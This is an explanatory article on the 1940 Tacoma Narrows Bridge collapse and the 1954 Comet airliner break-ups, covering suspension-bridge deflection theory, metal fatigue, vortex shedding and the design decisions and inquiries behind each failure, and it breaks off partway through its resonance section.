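# Tacoma Narrows, the de Havilland Comet and engineering failures outside validated experience

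## What happened at Tacoma and to the Comet, and what is validated experience?

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge over an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State, fell in 1940, four months after it opened. The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, less than two years after the type entered service. Both sets of designers used accepted methods but took a familiar kind of structure beyond the conditions in which earlier examples had proved safe. Engineers have argued ever since about whether the designers could have foreseen the failures with more testing or better theory. AI safety researchers face a related question about whether advanced AI systems might fail in ways that people could foresee only through theory.

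### The two events

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened on 1 July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet between its two towers, then the third-longest suspension span in the world, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. Its deck had moved up and down in the wind since the bridge was under construction, and local people called it Galloping Gertie. By ten o'clock on the morning of 7 November, the wind had reached 42 miles per hour, writes Griggs (2022), a restorer of historic bridges. The deck had been rising and falling about 38 times a minute, but it slowed to 12 cycles a minute and began to twist, tilting the roadway 45 degrees each way. A little over an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water. Three people had crawled off it, and the Bridge Failure Database's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge* entry lists no deaths or injuries.

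The Comet began passenger service on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet climbing out of Rome for London broke up at about 27,000 feet and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while engineers modified the aircraft to address every cause they could think of, and resumed them on 23 March. On 8 April, a second Comet, flying from Rome to Cairo, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 on board, and Britain withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case history, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, also counts an earlier break-up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, but the official explanation of that accident has always been the storm.

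A public inquiry followed. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) attributed the Elba accident to metal fatigue in the pressure cabin. The minister told the House of Commons that the court could give no definite answer for the Naples accident because the wreckage lay too deep to salvage (Hansard, 1955).

### Loads, stiffness and vibration

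A static load, such as a parked lorry, stays constant or changes slowly, so the structure settles under it and stops moving. A dynamic load changes fast enough for the structure's inertia to matter. If a weight lowered gently onto a spring compresses it by one centimetre, the same weight released all at once from the point where it just touches the spring will compress it by two before bouncing back.

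Stiffness is the force it takes to produce a given movement. A spring that needs 100 newtons to move by one centimetre is twice as stiff as one that needs 50. Stiffness is different from strength. A fishing rod bends a long way without breaking, while a pane of glass hardly bends before it shatters. Doubling the length of a beam that rests on two supports reduces its stiffness to one-eighth of what it was.

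After a push, a springy object vibrates at a particular rate, called its natural frequency. Quadrupling the object's stiffness doubles this frequency, and quadrupling its mass halves it. A long structure has many natural frequencies because it can move in many shapes. Two kinds of shape matter for a bridge deck. In bending, both edges rise and fall together. In torsion, one edge rises as the other falls, so the deck twists about its centre line.

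In *Galloping Gertie*, an essay for a physics textbook, Fuller and Zollman model the deck as a slice supported by two equal springs, one at each edge. Each spring has stiffness k, and the slice has mass M, width W and radius of gyration R, which measures how far the mass lies from the centre line. The natural frequency ω, in radians per second, is given by ω² = 2k/M for up-and-down motion (bending) and ω² = kW²/(2MR²) for twisting (torsion). Their figures for the Tacoma deck, per metre of length, are 1,500 newtons per metre for k and 4,300 kilograms for M, with a width of 12 metres and a radius of gyration of 4.8 metres. These give 8 cycles a minute in bending and 10 in torsion. The ratio of the torsion frequency to the bending frequency is W/2R, which doesn't depend on stiffness or mass. For Tacoma it is 1.25, so the two motions had nearly the same frequency. The model is crude, but its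 10 cycles a minute in torsion is not far from the 12 that observers counted on the last morning.

Resonance is a large response to an outside force whose frequency matches an object's natural frequency, as when someone pushes a swing in time with its motion. Fuller and Zollman attribute the Tacoma collapse to resonance. Many engineers reject that account because the wind itself did not pulse at a matching frequency and the deck's motion shaped the forces on it.

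How far an oscillation grows depends on damping, which is the energy lost in each cycle through friction, air resistance and movement in the joints. If each swing is 5 per cent smaller than the last, the motion halves in about 14 swings. Under some conditions, a moving structure takes in more energy from the air in each cycle than it loses, which engineers call negative damping. If each swing is then 5 per cent larger than the last, the motion doubles about every 14 swings until conditions change or something breaks.

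### Stress, cracks and margins

Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. A thousand-pound weight hanging from a bar with a cross-section of one square inch produces a stress of 1,000 pounds per square inch. The aluminium alloy of the Comet's skin had an ultimate strength of about 65,000 pounds per square inch, the stress at which a single steady pull would break it.

A metal usually yields well before it breaks. Until it yields it is elastic, meaning that it springs back when the load is removed, but beyond that point some of the stretch is permanent. The elastic range is small. A metre-long bar of mild steel stretches by little more than a millimetre before it yields.

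Stress is rarely even throughout a piece of metal. It rises well above the average near a hole, notch or sharp corner, because the force has to pass around it, and engineers call this a stress concentration. When a wide plate with a small round hole is under tension, the stress at the edge of the hole reaches three times the stress further away, and it can be higher still at a sharper corner. An engineer can therefore have the correct average stress for a region and still know little about the stress at its worst point.

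Repeated loads cause metal fatigue, in which cracks start and grow under loads too small to break the part at once. A paper clip bent back and forth snaps after a dozen or so bends, none of which would have broken it alone. The court's technical assessors wrote in a note for the Comet inquiry that, in all such failures, the closer the stress is to the breaking stress, the fewer repetitions the part survives. A part may last a few thousand cycles at high stress and many thousands or millions at low stress. Steel can bear loads below a certain level indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally have no such level. Parts made from the same drawings also vary greatly in how long they last, which the assessors called scatter. The court put this variation at 9 to 1 or more among highly stressed structures.

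Designers allow for this uncertainty with a factor of safety, the ratio of the load a structure should withstand to the load they expect it to meet. British rules for pressure cabins in the Comet's day set two such factors, both based on P, the working difference between cabin and outside pressure. In the Comet, P was about 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi). A cabin had to withstand 1⅓P, or 11 psi, without permanent deformation. Manufacturers showed this with a proof test, which applies a load above the working load once or occasionally. The cabin also had to reach 2P, or 16.5 psi, before the material reached its ultimate strength.

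A factor of safety covers only one way of failing, though. A cabin that can hold twice its working pressure once will not necessarily hold its working pressure for twice the required number of flights. Similarly, in their report to the federal government, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) found the bridge safe against all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, but added that criteria for static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

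### Validated experience and extrapolation

Validated experience is the range of sizes, loads, materials and conditions in which a kind of design has been shown to work. Extrapolation means using a rule or trend outside the range where anyone has checked it.

A steel footbridge beam resting on two supports, for example, sags under a load F at its middle by δ = FL³/(48EI), where L is the length, E the stiffness of the steel and I a measure of the size and shape of the cross-section. Suppose an engineer has checked this formula on spans of up to 3 metres, where a person weighing 750 newtons (about 76 kilograms) pushes the beam down by 0.27 millimetres. If the engineer then uses the same kind of beam over 12 metres, the formula gives 64 times as much sag, about 17 millimetres, and measuring the finished beam with a ruler while someone stood on it would confirm this.

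The formula leaves out vibration. A beam's natural frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its length, so if this beam vibrates at 40 cycles a second over 3 metres, it vibrates at 2.5 cycles a second over 12 metres. People take about two steps a second. When a force pulses at that rate on a beam with little damping, the movement is larger than the static formula gives by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the pulsing frequency divided by the natural frequency. The factor is 1.0025 over 3 metres, which is too small a difference to notice, but 2.8 over 12 metres. At about 13.4 metres the two frequencies coincide, and only damping limits the movement.

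The sag formula stayed accurate throughout for the effect it describes, but an effect it omits grew from a quarter of one per cent to a size that would drive people off the bridge. More tests of sag on short beams would have helped little, because each would have confirmed the formula again. The board of investigation under L. J. Sverdrup described Tacoma in similar terms in its 1941 findings, which Fuller and Zollman excerpt. It said the proportions of the bridge were so far from those of its predecessors that "forces heretofore not considered became dominant".

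Whether a design is outside the range of past experience depends on which quantity is compared. The Tacoma bridge was not new in length, since two longer suspension spans already stood, but it was new in slenderness. According to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, designers for many years kept the main span to no more than 150 times the depth of the stiffening structure along the deck. An early design for Tacoma had a stiffening structure 25 feet deep, for a ratio of 112. The one built was 8 feet deep, for a ratio of 350. According to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, the span was also 72 times the bridge's width, an unprecedented ratio.

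The Comet went beyond validated experience in other ways. It had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as the airliners then flying, and its cabin pressure difference was roughly 50 per cent greater than was usual. But the design methods were essentially those of other manufacturers. De Havilland's engineers knew that they were going, in the words of the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, "outside the range of previous experience", so they decided to test every part of the cabin structure. Designers can therefore be aware that they are extrapolating without knowing which neglected effect will grow.

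Every record-length bridge and every faster aircraft requires some extrapolation, and most of them stand or fly without trouble, so extrapolating is not a mistake in itself.

### Three ways for a theory to be missing

The Bridge Failure Database lists the cause of the Tacoma collapse as "Limited knowledge". That phrase could describe at least three situations, each of which requires different evidence.

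Perhaps nobody had the relevant theory. When railway axles began to snap in the 1840s after long periods of ordinary running, no engineer could have calculated how long an axle would last; August Wöhler's systematic tests came in the following decades. Ammann, one of the three engineers on the federal board, placed Tacoma in this class. In a passage Griggs quotes, he wrote that structures which project "into new fields of magnitude" raise problems that neither theory nor practical experience is adequate to solve. Ammann was hardly a detached witness, because he was a leading designer of suspension bridges and had worked extensively with Leon Moisseiff, the consulting engineer behind the slender Tacoma deck. Testing the claim that nobody had the theory requires a search of the literature of the time, including literature that bridge engineers did not read.

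Such a search may show that another profession had the theory. By 1940 aircraft engineers had a mathematical treatment of flutter, an oscillation in which a structure's own motion draws energy from a steady airflow. By 1954 the idea was so routine in aviation that the committee investigating the Elba accident listed flutter of the control surfaces first among the possible causes. Suspension bridge designers of the 1930s made no comparable use of it. They might not have been able to borrow it unchanged, because a theory for thin wings may not hold for a bridge deck.

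The third possibility is that a theory exists, perhaps in the designers' own profession, but not yet in a form they can use. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Structural design failures* describes how part of the Cleddau Bridge in Wales collapsed during construction in 1970, killing four workers. A steel diaphragm, a plate inside the hollow girder, had buckled at a pier. To predict that, the designers would have needed a computer model of how the thin plates would bend out of shape and the steel would yield. Such a model was difficult to implement at the time, and the code of practice did not cover the behaviour either.

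Some real cases, such as fatigue, do not fit neatly into one class. The Comet assessors wrote that engineers had studied fatigue for more than a hundred years and that the principles of designing against it were simple and widely known, but that the stress a given material can bear for a given number of cycles "can be determined only by experiment". An aircraft designer in 1950 could therefore predict from theory that repeated pressure would eventually crack a cabin, but needed a test to find out how many flights that would take.

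## Why were suspension bridge decks so slender by 1940?

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows deck had a theory that was half a century old by 1940 and that engineers had used on the largest suspension bridges in the world. It predicted well how far a deck would bend under traffic. It also showed that long decks needed much less stiffening than older bridges had, and over thirty years designers used less and less.

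### From Rankine to Melan

The cable of a suspension bridge changes shape with its load. Under the bridge's own weight, which is nearly even along the span, it hangs close to a parabola. A heavy train a quarter of the way across pulls the cable down there and lets it rise on the far side, and the deck moves with it. Builders limit this movement by running either a stiffening truss, which is an open lattice, or a solid-sided stiffening girder along the deck.

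The French engineer Claude Navier's 1823 analysis of an unstiffened bridge showed that the cable has stiffness of its own, according to Buonopane and Billington's *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (1993). Navier observed that heavier and longer spans need less stiffness from the deck, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*. Buonopane and Billington also find that builders adopted the stiffening truss largely because nineteenth-century decks moved in the wind, but the theories that followed sized the truss for traffic.

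The Scottish engineer William Rankine introduced the first of these methods in 1858, according to Wang (2025) in *Existence, uniqueness, and approximability of solutions to the classical Melan equation*. Rankine in effect assumed a truss stiff enough to spread any load evenly along the cable. With the later elastic method, engineers calculated the cable's share of the load from how far the cable stretches and the truss bends, but they still calculated every force using the bridge's unloaded shape. According to Griggs in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, New York's Williamsburg Bridge of 1903, with trusses 40 feet deep, was the last major bridge designed this way.

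Josef Melan, an Austrian engineer, published the deflection theory in 1888. Melan calculated the forces on the loaded shape. The difference shows up at any vertical cut through the span. The loads produce a bending moment there, a turning effect in foot-pounds. The cable resists it with a moment equal to its horizontal tension times its depth below the line joining the tower tops, and the girder has to supply the rest. Builders adjust the hangers so that the cable carries the dead load (the weight of the bridge) alone. When traffic arrives, the cable's tension rises and the cable also sinks, so both of the numbers in its product grow. Subtracting the cable's new moment from that of all the loads leaves the moment in the girder:

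M = M0 − Hp·y − (Hw + Hp)·η

- M is the bending moment in the girder at the cut.
- M0 is the moment that the traffic would cause there in a simple beam of the same span with no cable.
- Hw is the horizontal cable tension from the dead load.
- Hp is the extra horizontal tension from the traffic.
- y is the depth of the cable below the line joining the tower tops, before the traffic arrives.
- η is the further distance that the cable and deck sink under the traffic.

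The elastic method uses only M = M0 − Hp·y. It omits the last term because η is small, perhaps a few feet in a span of thousands. But on a long, heavy bridge, Hw is tens of millions of pounds, so multiplying it by even a few feet gives a large moment.

The extra term complicates the mathematics because the sinking and the girder's moment depend on each other. Stresses don't rise in proportion to the load, so a designer can't calculate the effects of two loads separately and add them, as *An Influence-Line Analysis for Suspension Bridges* (1956) explains. Leon Moisseiff, then an engineer for the City of New York, turned the theory into a working method and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. In a 1940 textbook, Theodore von Kármán and Maurice Biot called Melan's equation the fundamental equation of the suspension bridge, according to *Torsional instability and sensitivity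 analysis in a suspension bridge model* (2018). Von Kármán joined the federal board that investigated the Tacoma Narrows collapse soon afterwards.

### The theory applied to Tacoma

At the middle of an evenly loaded span, the dead-load moment is wL²/8, where w is the weight per foot and L is the span. The cable balances this moment with its horizontal tension, Hw, times the sag, f, so Hw = wL²/(8f). WSDOT gives the weight of Tacoma's centre span as 5,700 pounds per foot, and the sag was 232 feet. The tension is therefore 5,700 × 2,800² ÷ (8 × 232), or about 24.1 million pounds for the two cables together. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, use a figure about 9 per cent higher.

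Now suppose the deck bends into two half-waves, with one half of the span rising while the other sinks. This shape is easy to analyse because the two halves have opposite effects on the cable's length, so Hp is close to zero. For a wave with k = 2π/L, the cable pulls each foot of deck back with a force of Hw·k² for every foot of displacement, and the girder adds EI·k⁴, with E and I as in the footbridge formula. Arioli and Gazzola take E as 210 gigapascals and I as 0.15 m⁴ for the deck as a whole. With these values, one foot of displacement at the crest of the wave produces a restoring force per foot of deck of 121 pounds from the cable and about 2 pounds from the girder, so the cable supplies 98 per cent of the stiffness.

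If traffic loads the bridge in the same pattern, the elastic method assigns all of M0 to the girder, while the deflection theory assigns it one sixty-fourth. A shallower girder also carries less of the moment, and when a deck bends to a given curve, the stress in the girder's top and bottom edges is proportional to its depth. According to the deflection theory, much of the moment in a deep truss therefore results from its own stiffness, and a designer who makes it shallower can expect the stresses to fall.

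The same stiffnesses give a natural frequency of 8 cycles a minute, which agrees with Fuller and Zollman's spring model. For nine half-waves, the girder's share rises to about a quarter and the frequency rises to 41 cycles a minute, close to the 38 that observers counted on the last morning before the deck began to twist. So the theory described the bridge's vertical stiffness well, even in waves much shorter than those it was meant for.

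Melan's equation leaves out torsion, because η stands for a single movement across the whole width of the deck. It also leaves out air forces that depend on the deck's own motion. A designer using the equation chooses the load first and then calculates the deflection, but the forces from air flowing past a moving deck change as the deck moves. The equation also doesn't show the full benefit of weight. When the cable supplies nearly all the stiffness, the weight cancels out of the frequency, which then depends almost entirely on the sag. A light deck and a heavy one with the same sag oscillate at nearly the same rate, but a given air force moves the light one further.

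### How slender the decks became

In the table below, the widths for the Williamsburg and Manhattan bridges are those of the whole deck, and the other widths are the distances between the trusses or girders at the sides of the deck.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (ft) | Deck depth (ft) | Depth to span | Width (ft) | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 1:40 | 118 | 1:14 |
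| Manhattan | 1909 | 1,470 | 25 | 1:59 | 120 | 1:12 |
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | 10–12 | 1:350–1:292 | 106 | 1:33 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 1:168 | 90 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 1:209 | 74 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 1:350 | 39 | 1:72 |

Griggs writes that before Tacoma the most extreme ratio of depth to span was 1:84. That can't be right. The Golden Gate Bridge was already at twice that figure, and the Bronx-Whitestone went further still. (Griggs also gives the Manhattan Bridge a span of 1,590 feet, which is close to the Brooklyn Bridge's.)

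Sources disagree on how slender the George Washington Bridge was. WSDOT lists a depth of 36 feet and a ratio of 1:120, but these figures are inconsistent with each other, and neither fits the bridge as it opened in 1931, with one deck and no stiffening truss. The lower deck was added in the 1960s. STRUCTURE magazine gives the original ratio as 1:350, against a usual 1:60 for earlier long spans, while Stefan Al, in *Supertall*, gives a depth of 12 feet and a ratio of 1:292. If the 1:350 figure is right, Tacoma's depth ratio had a precedent from nine years earlier.

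But the George Washington Bridge was extremely heavy. It hung from four cables of 26,474 wires each, while Tacoma hung from two cables of 6,308 wires of about the same thickness, so the George Washington's cables had more than eight times as much wire in cross-section. It was also nearly three times as wide. Tacoma combined the shallowness of the George Washington with a lightness and narrowness that engineers had not yet tried on a long span.

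Besides theory, designers had reasons of cost and fashion to follow the George Washington's example. A slender deck needed less steel, which made the bridge cheaper. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski told HistoryNet that engineers of the 1930s wanted bridges that looked like ribbons of steel. Money and a second piece of theory, about side wind, also influenced the choice at Tacoma, so *History and Esthetics in Suspension Bridges* (1977) overstates the case when it argues that the assumption behind the George Washington, that a deck could do without vertical stiffness, "led directly" to Tacoma.

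### Wind as a sideways push

Moisseiff and Lienhard (1933), in *Suspension Bridges Under the Action of Lateral Forces*, extended the deflection theory to wind. A steady wind moves a deck further sideways than it moves the cables above. The hangers then lean, and the deck's weight pulls it back towards the line of the cables, like a pendulum. If a deck weighs 4,000 pounds per foot, hangs on 100-foot hangers and moves 5 feet sideways relative to the cables, the hangers pull it back with about 200 pounds per foot. Moisseiff and Lienhard calculated that the cables could take up to half of the wind load in this way. The deck's bracing then had less wind load to resist, so a deck could be narrower for its length.

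Eleven engineers published comments on the paper in Pratley, Ellis and colleagues (1933), *Pratley on Lateral Forces on Suspension Bridges*. One of them was Glenn Woodruff, who later served with von Kármán on the federal board. Tacoma's designers did take wind into account, but the method treated it as a constant horizontal pressure, which can't make a deck rise, fall or twist in a growing oscillation.

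### From 25-foot trusses to 8-foot girders

Clark Eldridge, the state highway department's lead engineer for the project, completed the first design in the spring of 1938. It had a main span of 2,600 feet, a sag of 260 feet and stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, and Eldridge put the cost at $11 million. Traffic surveys justified only two lanes, so the trusses were just 39 feet apart. With a width-to-span ratio of 1:67, the design was already much narrower for its length than the Golden Gate Bridge, at 1:47. Moisseiff kept Eldridge's width, though people often blame him for the bridge's narrowness.

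The state asked for money from the Public Works Administration (PWA), a federal agency that financed construction during the Depression. Eldridge later wrote that Moisseiff and the firm of Moran & Proctor had gone to the agency and offered a bridge for no more than $7 million, and that the agency then would not approve more. J. J. Madigan of the PWA denied that it had ever nominated or preferred anyone. Griggs thinks Eldridge was probably closer to the truth, and WSDOT states outright that the agency required the state to hire Moisseiff.

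Moisseiff lengthened the main span to 2,800 feet, shortened the side spans, reduced the cable sag to 232 feet and replaced the trusses with plate girders 8 feet deep. Reducing the sag increases the tension in the cable, and Moisseiff argued that this would replace the stiffness lost by removing the trusses. Griggs quotes the claim that one "could reduce truss depth without adversely affecting bridge stiffness."

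For the two half-waves in the earlier example, the claim nearly holds. With the same dead load, Eldridge's cables would have resisted each foot of displacement with 108 pounds per foot of deck, compared with 121 for Moisseiff's. Moisseiff's girders added 2 pounds. Eldridge's trusses would have added about 25 if their top and bottom members held as much steel as the edges of those girders. The totals are about 134 pounds for Eldridge's design and 123 for Moisseiff's, so by this measure trusses three times as deep would have made the bridge less than 10 per cent stiffer. But the measure doesn't distinguish an open truss, which lets the wind through, from a solid plate, which blocks it. WSDOT quotes a senior structural engineer who has no doubt that Eldridge's bridge would have been stable in the wind that destroyed Moisseiff's.

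Lacey Murrow, the highway department's director, asked three engineers to review the new design. In their report of 31 August 1938, which Griggs quotes, they said they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They conceded that the ratio of width to span was unprecedented and might look excessive to people with no experience of such bridges. They wrote that the deflection theory had "proven beyond doubt" that only drivers' comfort limited how narrow a bridge could be. On depth, they cited the George Washington Bridge, which stood without a stiffening truss. They even thought the span could be considerably longer at the same width.

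They argued partly from weight, holding that a bridge has less need of a stiffening truss as its dead load grows relative to the traffic load. They noted that dead load accounted for about six-sevenths of the total stress in Tacoma's cables. But even a light deck can have a high ratio of dead load to traffic load if it carries little traffic, as Tacoma's would. The George Washington Bridge was also heavy in absolute terms, which is what matters when the force comes from the wind.

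Another reviewer, T. L. Condron (Griggs spells the name Condon), was more cautious and recommended that the state seriously consider widening the bridge before letting the contract. But Condron admitted to not being qualified to check the design of a long suspension span, and called this one "probably technically sound notwithstanding its narrowness". Griggs thinks both reviewers gave Moisseiff the benefit of the doubt because of his reputation. Moisseiff had consulted on most of the great suspension bridges of the period, but had never before been the chief designer of one.

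The state adopted Moisseiff's changes over Eldridge's objections. David Glenn, the PWA's field engineer, refused to approve the finished bridge because of what he called faults in its design, but the agency overruled him. Eldridge complained that people with money had forced a cheap design on the state, but his protest doesn't show that he foresaw the failure. When the deck began to bounce in 1940, he told a newspaper that the motion was no danger to the bridge.

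### The bridges that wind had already destroyed

By WSDOT's count, windstorms destroyed or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, seven in Europe and three in the United States. Arioli and Gazzola list the failures of the Brighton Chain Pier in England in 1836 and the Wheeling Bridge over the Ohio River in 1854 as cases of twisting oscillation. Engineers of the time discussed the problem. W. A. Provis published a paper in 1841 on the effect of wind on the Menai Bridge in Wales, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable in wind.

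Four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed this history in the trade journal *Engineering News-Record*. According to WSDOT, he wrote that the bridge's movements were not new but "had simply been forgotten".

According to WSDOT, the best designers of the 1930s still knew of the earlier failures but blamed them on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. They thought wind moved a deck sideways, and the bridge historian David Billington found "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all." Reminding these designers of the old collapses would have done little, because they already had an explanation, though it would have helped engineers who had never heard of them. The recent record also seemed reassuring because no major suspension bridge had failed since 1889, but most of the long spans of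 that period were much heavier or wider than Tacoma.

Civil engineers also had newer work on wind forces available to them. In 1934 and 1935 W. W. Pagon wrote a series of articles for them on the subject, including "What aerodynamics can teach the civil engineer", in the same journal that later published Finch. Linda Hall Library's *Bridges* describes the eight articles as neglected until Tacoma fell and essential reading immediately afterwards.

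### Did Steinman predict the failure?

The popular story that David Steinman predicted the failure in 1938 is doubtful. Steinman, a leading designer who had translated Melan's book into English in 1913, is supposed to have made the prediction at a meeting of the American Society of Civil Engineers, with Moisseiff in the audience, while the bridge was under construction. Construction began on 23 November 1938, so the meeting would have to have taken place in the last weeks of the year. The usual account also includes none of Steinman's words from the meeting.

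Steinman was also a rival with a grievance. The Tacoma Chamber of Commerce had dropped him in 1931 after he proposed his own bridge, and his design was not especially cautious. According to WSDOT, it would have had a centre span of 2,400 feet, and a 1938 newspaper described a deck only 26 feet wide, 10 feet narrower than the roadway and sidewalks Moisseiff provided. Steinman's Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, which opened in 1939 with shallow plate girders, also moved in the wind. He may well have criticised Tacoma's proportions in 1938, as Petroski says some engineers did, but the claim that he specifically predicted a collapse needs better evidence than this. After the Tacoma bridge fell, Steinman said that "the entire profession shares in the responsibility".

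## What made the Tacoma Narrows Bridge tear itself apart?

The deck began to move in the first week of May 1940, while workmen were still finishing its floor. Some of them chewed lemons to ward off seasickness. When the state's engineers asked Moisseiff about the motion, he admitted that two other recent bridges, the Bronx-Whitestone and the Deer Isle, were moving the same way on a much smaller scale, according to WSDOT.

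### Four months of bouncing

Until the morning of the collapse, people saw the deck move only vertically. It moved in standing waves, in which points called nodes stay still while the stretches between them rise and fall. Fuller, Lang and Lang (2000), in *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse*, a guide to the film of the disaster, report between zero and eight nodes between the towers. The most common motion had no nodes, ran at 8 cycles a minute and never exceeded 2 feet from crest to trough. The largest had two nodes, ran at 12 cycles a minute and reached about 5 feet, and drivers saw the car ahead disappear and reappear. Stronger winds tended to produce faster waves, but not bigger ones. The deck sometimes moved several feet in a wind of 3 or 4 miles per hour, and at other times stayed still in a wind of 35 miles per hour.

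The engineers attributed the bounce to the wind's sideways push, which their design method allowed for. In July they told the *Tacoma News Tribune* that the wind swung the main span to one side, which drew the towers together and lifted the side spans. The deck then swung back, they said, and sent a wave along the centre. If they were right, stronger winds should have made bigger waves, but the records showed no such pattern.

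None of the remedies worked on the main span. Four hydraulic buffers at the towers made no noticeable difference and soon stopped working. Diagonal ties joined the main cables to the girders at mid-span. In October workmen tied the side spans to anchors on land with steadying cables. These helped only the side spans, and one of them broke in a high wind on 1 November.

The Toll Bridge Authority had meanwhile hired F. Bert Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the problem with models. One model was of the whole bridge, and the other, at 1:20, reproduced a short section of the deck. (WSDOT gives the full model's scale as 1:200 and its length as 54 feet, which can't both be right for a bridge about 5,000 feet long.) Defence research took priority, so Farquharson didn't finish until 2 November. He blamed the solid girders and proposed either cutting holes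 in them or covering them with curved steel fairings to deflect the wind. On 6 November he and Eldridge chose the fairings and expected to have enough in place within ten days to steady the bridge in a south wind.

Farquharson had also seen the model twist under certain conditions. He later told reporters that such a motion on the real bridge "would be the end of the bridge". But as he watched the deck twist on 7 November, he still believed that it would settle down.

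### The morning of 7 November

At 7:30 the wind blew across the bridge from the southwest at 38 miles per hour. Eldridge drove over at about 8:30 and thought the deck was moving less than on other days. By 9:30, when Farquharson arrived with a film camera, engineers at the east end measured the wind at 42 miles per hour, and fishermen near the west end reported substantially stronger wind. The deck was rising and falling in eight or nine segments, 36 to 38 times a minute, by about 3 feet from crest to trough.

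Sources disagree on whether this wind was exceptional. Fuller and colleagues call it stronger than any the bridge had experienced, but WSDOT writes that the deck had stayed steady that autumn in storms with winds of over 50 miles per hour. If WSDOT is right, wind speed alone can't explain why the deck twisted that day.

The twisting began at 10:03 and, according to WSDOT, was small at first but gigantic by 10:07. The two halves of the main span tilted in opposite directions about a node at mid-span, first at 14 cycles a minute and then at 12. Estimates of the greatest tilt range from 35 to 45 degrees each way; at 45 degrees, one edge of the deck stood about 28 feet above the other. The centre line of the roadway hardly moved, and Farquharson walked along it to try to rescue a dog from an abandoned car.

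The wind dropped for a short time and the span steadied. Concrete began to fall at about 10:30. At 11:02 a 600-foot length of roadway broke away, and by 11:10 nearly all of the main span was in the water.

Most people know the twisting from video, but most versions run too fast. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, counted 100 video frames to each twist, which at 30 frames a second makes 18 cycles a minute. Farquharson had timed 12 with a stopwatch. The cameraman shot the twisting at 16 frames a second, the usual speed for silent film, but the technicians who transferred it to video assumed 24, so the motion appears 50 per cent too fast. The shot of the roadway falling plays at the correct speed because a different camera filmed it at 24 frames a second. Olson and colleagues checked this by measuring the acceleration of the falling pieces.

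### What the federal board concluded

The board of Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff reported in March 1941, and Griggs reprints its fifteen conclusions. The board treated the vertical motion and the twisting separately. It thought that wind turbulence had "probably induced" the vertical motion, and it found "no convincing evidence" that aerodynamic instability, by which it meant negative damping, was the cause. For twisting it came close to the opposite conclusion, that at higher wind speeds such oscillations, "when once induced", tended to grow. WSDOT omits this distinction when it says the board blamed the whole failure on random turbulence.

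The board was "reasonably certain" that the first part to fail was a band clamped around the north cable at mid-span, which held the diagonal ties. The band slipped along the cable, and the board thought this "probably initiated" the twisting.

Ammann and colleagues thought the bridge's underlying fault was its extraordinary flexibility, and they doubted that any arrangement of extra stays could have made up for it. They also had doubts about the fairings, because the evidence on whether these would have reduced the vertical motion was inconclusive, and some evidence suggested they would have made the deck less stable in twisting. Eldridge was sketching those fairings and getting prices for the steel on the morning the bridge fell. Farquharson's other proposal, holes in the girders, looks better in hindsight, since Fuller and colleagues report that later wind-tunnel tests favoured it.

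### Resonance with the wind

Two days after the collapse the *New York Times* compared the bridge to a pendulum tapped at just the right moments, and physics textbooks of the 1960s repeated the idea. Ordinary gusts can't supply the taps, because they come at irregular intervals. Vortex shedding can, at least in principle. When air flows past a body that isn't streamlined, swirls break away from its upper and lower sides in turn, and each one gives the body a small push up or down. They break away at a frequency of

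f = St·U/D

- U is the wind speed.
- D is the depth of the body facing the wind.
- St is the Strouhal number, which depends on the body's shape.

Cheruku (2018), in *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie*, uses a Strouhal number of 0.11 for the Tacoma deck. With girders 8 feet deep and a wind of 42 miles per hour, or 61.6 feet per second, the frequency of the wind's pushes is 0.11 × 61.6 ÷ 8, or about 0.85 cycles a second. (Cheruku rounds this to 1.) That is about four times the frequency at which the deck was twisting, 0.2 cycles a second. The same formula shows that the pushes would have matched the twisting in a wind of about 10 miles per hour. The bridge must have met such winds often, and it had never twisted in them.

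Resonance explains the earlier bouncing better. Vortex shedding would match 38 cycles a minute at about 31 miles per hour, not very far from the wind speed that morning, and the formula also predicts faster waves in stronger winds. The match need not be exact, because a body that is already vibrating can pull the shedding into step with itself over a range of wind speeds, an effect called lock-in. Cheruku accepts lock-in as the likely cause of the months of bouncing and notes that it limits itself as the motion grows. But some records don't fit. Observers once saw 4-foot waves at 16 cycles a minute in a wind of 3 to 4 miles per hour, when the formula requires about 13 miles per hour.

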